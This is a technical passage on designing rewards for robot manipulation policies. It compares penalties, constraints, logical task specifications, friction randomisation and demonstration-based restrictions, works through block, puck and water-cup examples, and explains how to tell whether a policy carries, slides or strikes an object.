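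The penalty has to cover the harm the designer wants to prevent. For example, a penalty for dragging the block does not apply when the robot throws it. A penalty can also discourage the robot from trying at all. When Andrychowicz and colleagues tested rewards that penalised moving the box away from its target, some robots learned not to touch the box.

Capping the penalty reduces this danger but introduces another. *HANDFUL*, in which a robot hand holds one object while doing something else, penalises contact force on the fingers that should stay free, but the penalty stops growing once it reaches a fixed maximum. If a designer penalised hitting the table the same way, a robot that already hit hard enough to reach the cap could hit even harder without a larger penalty.

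The designer can also limit how often a harm occurs instead of setting a price. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) uses this approach for a walking robot. Training maximises the expected return subject to

P[c(s, a) > 0] ≤ ε,

where c is positive whenever the robot breaks a rule and ε is the largest acceptable probability. The probability refers to time steps, not whole episodes. With ε at 0.01 and 100-step episodes, the robot could break the rule for roughly one step in every attempt, which is long enough to knock over a glass. For rare but serious harms, a limit on the share of episodes makes more sense.

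### Giving the slide its own path

When one stage depends on an earlier one, a gate between them excludes nothing useful. In *HANDFUL*, the hand has to grasp a block and keep hold of it while pressing a button or pulling a drawer with its other fingers. The grasp is part of the success condition, so no valid shortcut can skip it. The block on the table has to be grasped to be carried but not to be slid, so the designer can require a grasp for carrying and set different conditions for sliding.

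Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, use a task language that can express this. In their notation, "achieve" means that a condition must hold at some point, "ensuring" means that it must hold throughout, a semicolon means "and then", and "or" separates alternatives. The block task could be

carry = achieve grasped; achieve lifted; (achieve above region ensuring gripped and lifted); achieve placed

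slide = achieve placed ensuring (on the table and slower than 10 cm/s)

task = carry or slide.

This reward accepts a proper carry and a slow slide but rejects a fast strike. The carry needs its own "ensuring" clause, because otherwise the reward would also accept a token lift followed by a strike.

Their algorithm, DIRL, turns the specification into a graph whose connections are subtasks, such as getting from grasped to lifted. It trains a policy for each subtask when the search needs one, estimates the probability P that the policy succeeds, and gives the connection a weight of −log P. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed. If the whole carry succeeds in 86% of attempts and the slide in 80%, DIRL chooses the carry, but it would switch to the slide if the slide's success rate rose to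 90%. DIRL doesn't consider speed when it chooses a path, so the slide loses the advantage it gained from discounting.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested the algorithm on navigation and on a simulated Fetch arm, where it did better than earlier methods as the specifications became more complex. But the success probabilities come from the simulator, so a fragile slide could still look like the most reliable path. The designer also has to list the slide in advance, a limitation shared by the theorems on permissive reward machines.

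### Removing the gate later

A gate may be needed only while the robot learns to grasp. The designer can train with the gate until the robot carries the block reliably, then remove it to permit shortcuts and continue training.

An and colleagues similarly let the stage weights for their legged robots adapt early in training, then fix them after a robot completes the last stage in five consecutive episodes. If the box falls far from the target late in the task, the stage rules prevent their first policy from returning to the start, but their second policy, which has no stage counter, can treat the fallen box as a new pickup. The rewards for every stage stay in place, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a robot is no longer rewarded for following the order.

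In the block example, removing both the gate and the stage bonuses leaves the sparse returns of 4.48 for the carry and 6.05 for the slide. A robot that has learned to carry may rarely try sliding and never discover that sliding has the higher return. It may also find the slide and abandon the carry, as the policy in *SimpleVLA-RL* did with the can. Removing the gate therefore suits tasks where either route is acceptable, but it doesn't enforce a required lift or guarantee that the robot will find a better route.

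### Varying friction and mass

Training in many slightly different simulators lowers the return of routes that work only under particular conditions. Suppose the region extends 3 cm either side of a point 20 cm from the block, and the friction coefficient between block and table varies evenly from 0.2 to 0.4. If the robot can't tell what the friction is, it has to use the same striking speed every time. The best speed is the one that would stop the block at the center of the region if the coefficient were 0.34. At that speed, the block stops in the region when the coefficient is between about 0.30 and 0.40, which is 52% of the time.

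The table uses the sparse reward and assumes that the slow push succeeds 95% of the time when friction varies.

| Route | Finishes at step | Return, fixed friction | Expected return, varied friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 80 | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| Slow push | 50 | 6.05 | 5.75 |
| Strike | 40 | 6.69 | 3.49 |

The strike is the best route when friction is fixed, but it becomes the worst when friction varies, and the slow push is still better than the carry. This change requires no reward term for speed or grasping. Varying the block's mass has a similar effect.

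Variation helps only if it covers the simulation errors that a shortcut could exploit. If the gripper pads have unrealistically high friction, as they did in OmniReset, varying the table's friction won't expose a grasp that depends on the pads' friction. Too much variation can also make a good slide look unreliable, for instance when the range includes surfaces much rougher than the real table.

A lifting route may also depend on the simulator giving more accurate box positions than a real robot can sense. Andrychowicz and colleagues first trained their pick-and-place policy with exact box positions, and it succeeded in two of five trials on a real robot. After they retrained it with random position errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in all five. Five trials are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

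### Staying close to the demonstrations

The designer can also restrict the policy to behaviour that people have demonstrated on a real robot. SCORE, the method of Yu and colleagues that kept to actions the base policy could already produce, had by far the best real-world results in their comparison. Shi and colleagues use a softer restriction. While the policy practises in simulation, training minimises

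L = L_RL + β × L_imitation,

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, L_imitation measures how badly the policy predicts the actions in real demonstrations, and β sets the strength of the restriction. A slide that earns enough reward can still outweigh the imitation term.

Across four tasks on a real arm, average success was 64.0% for OpenVLA and 66.1% for π0.5, up from 40.0% and 45.9% with imitation of a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. These results don't show which routes the policies took.

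Both methods allow pushing if people demonstrated it, but they may exclude a better route that nobody demonstrated. Kim and colleagues' reward follows the contacts in one real demonstration, and it leaves the robot more freedom in how it moves but less in what it touches. If the demonstration shows a grasp, each of these methods discourages sliding, even on a table where sliding would work well.

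### A steel puck on a smooth table

Consider a heavy steel puck that a robot has to move across a smooth table that it won't scratch. The puck is low and hard to grip, so sliding is a sensible way to move it. The main danger is that it slides off the edge. A suitable reward is

r = 10 × placed − 5 × fallen.

"Placed" is 1 when the puck has been still inside the region for ten steps and the gripper is at least 5 cm away. "Fallen" is 1 when the puck leaves the table. Either event ends the episode. The table compares this reward with the strict gating used in the block example, which does not penalize a fall. In every case, the robot first touches the puck at step 20.

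| What the robot does | Puck reward | Strict gating |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the puck into the region by step 80 | 4.48 | 6.70 |
| Slides it slowly into the region by step 50 | 6.05 | 0.82 |
| Strikes it into the region by step 40 | 6.69 | 0.82 |
| Strikes it off the table at step 30 | −3.70 | 0.82 |

The puck reward favors the slow slide over the carry and allows a strike if the strike is reliable enough. If every missed strike sends the puck off the table, a strike has to succeed about 94% of the time to beat a slow slide that always works. The designer should vary the friction during training so that the robot can't reach this rate by learning one exact speed.

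Some tasks are meant to involve striking an object. In the Fetch sliding task, Plappert and colleagues put the target beyond the arm's reach on a long, slippery table, so the robot has to hit the puck and let friction stop it. A reward that required the robot to grip the puck all the way to the target would make this task impossible.

If the robot learns too slowly from the puck reward, the designer can add potential-based shaping for the distance to the region, which won't change the ranking of the routes. An ordinary distance reward might change that ranking. Plappert and colleagues observe that such rewards favour going straight for the goal, even when getting a proper grasp first would help.

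### An open cup of water

For an open cup, the harm is the spilled water, and a robot can spill while carrying as well as while sliding. A suitable reward is

r = 10 × placed − 2 × (millilitres spilled in this step).

"Placed" means the cup is upright and at rest in the region, with the gripper clear of it. The episode ends once the robot has spilled 5 ml. This limits the total penalty to 10 without letting the robot spill more without penalty after reaching that limit.

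| What the robot does | Water spilled | Cup reward | Strict gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the cup level, finishing at step 80 | None | 4.48 | 6.70 |
| Carries it at a slant, finishing at step 80 | 2 ml at step 60 | 2.29 | 6.70 |
| Slides it smoothly, finishing at step 50 | None | 6.05 | 0.82 |
| Slides it in jerks, finishing at step 50 | 2 ml at step 35 | 3.24 | 0.82 |
| Knocks it over | 5 ml at step 25 | −7.78 | 0.82 |

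Strict gating gives the slanted carry its full return even though it spills, and withholds the placing reward from the smooth slide, which doesn't spill. The cup reward ranks a smooth slide first and a level carry second. With a penalty of only 0.5 per millilitre spilled, however, the jerky slide would return 5.35, more than the level carry. The penalty must be above about 1.1 per millilitre for the level carry to return more.

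If the owner also worries about scratches, the reward can include the earlier penalty for dragging. A penalty of 0.1 per centimetre over 30 cm lowers the smooth slide's reward to 3.94, which makes the level carry the best route.

Simulating water takes a lot of computing power, so the designer may prefer to estimate the risk of a spill from the cup's motion. When an upright cup accelerates sideways at a rate a, the water surface settles at a slope of a/g, where g is 9.81 m/s². In a cup of radius R, the water rises at the wall by

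R × a/g.

In a cup with a 4 cm radius, water that sits 1 cm below the rim reaches it when the cup accelerates horizontally at about 2.5 m/s². Tilting a stationary cup by 14 degrees has the same effect. The reward could therefore penalize any acceleration or tilt above a somewhat lower limit.

This estimate ignores sloshing. If the robot shoves the cup about three times a second, each wave can build on the last until the water spills, even if no single shove exceeds the limit. A sliding cup could move this way if it repeatedly sticks and slips. The designer should check the final policy by weighing a real cup before and after each attempt.

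### Finding out which route the robot takes

The overall success rate doesn't show whether a policy carries, slides or strikes the box. In the standard Fetch pick-and-place task, a policy that only pushes could reach about 56% of the targets. A policy that can lift the box but often drops it might have the same score. Reporting success separately for targets on the table and targets above it would distinguish the two policies.

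For each attempt, researchers can record when each stage indicator first holds and when it stops holding. They should also measure how far the object moves in the gripper above the table, on the table while the robot is touching it, and with no contact. They can then classify the attempt as a carry, a slide or a strike, depending on how the object covered most of the distance. Recording the peak contact force and any spills would show whether the route caused harm.

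Researchers need to classify failed attempts by route as well, because successes alone show how common each route is among them but not how reliable it is. The following invented results show how a policy that never strikes might perform in 100 attempts under each of three conditions.

| Test | Successful carries | Successful slides | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 18 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 94% |
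| More slippery table | 18 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 74% |
| Target raised by 10 cm | 27 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 27% |

The policy looks excellent on the original table, but most of its successes depend on sliding. On the slippery table, only the slides become less reliable. Sliding can't succeed with a raised target, so that test shows how often the robot switches to carrying, which it does in only 30 attempts. If it had carried the object in nearly all attempts, this would have suggested that it slid the object on the original table even though it had learned to lift.

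Raised targets are a fair test only if the policy has trained with them. Otherwise, it might fail because the target is unfamiliar, even if it can grasp and lift well. Success rates for rare routes are also uncertain. With 18 successes in 20 carries, the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. Researchers should report each training run separately, since policies trained with different random seeds may prefer different routes.

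Another way to check the classification is to lock the gripper's fingers, as in the Fetch pushing task. If the policy succeeds just as often with them locked, it doesn't need a grasp, even if the log shows the fingers closing on the object in every attempt.
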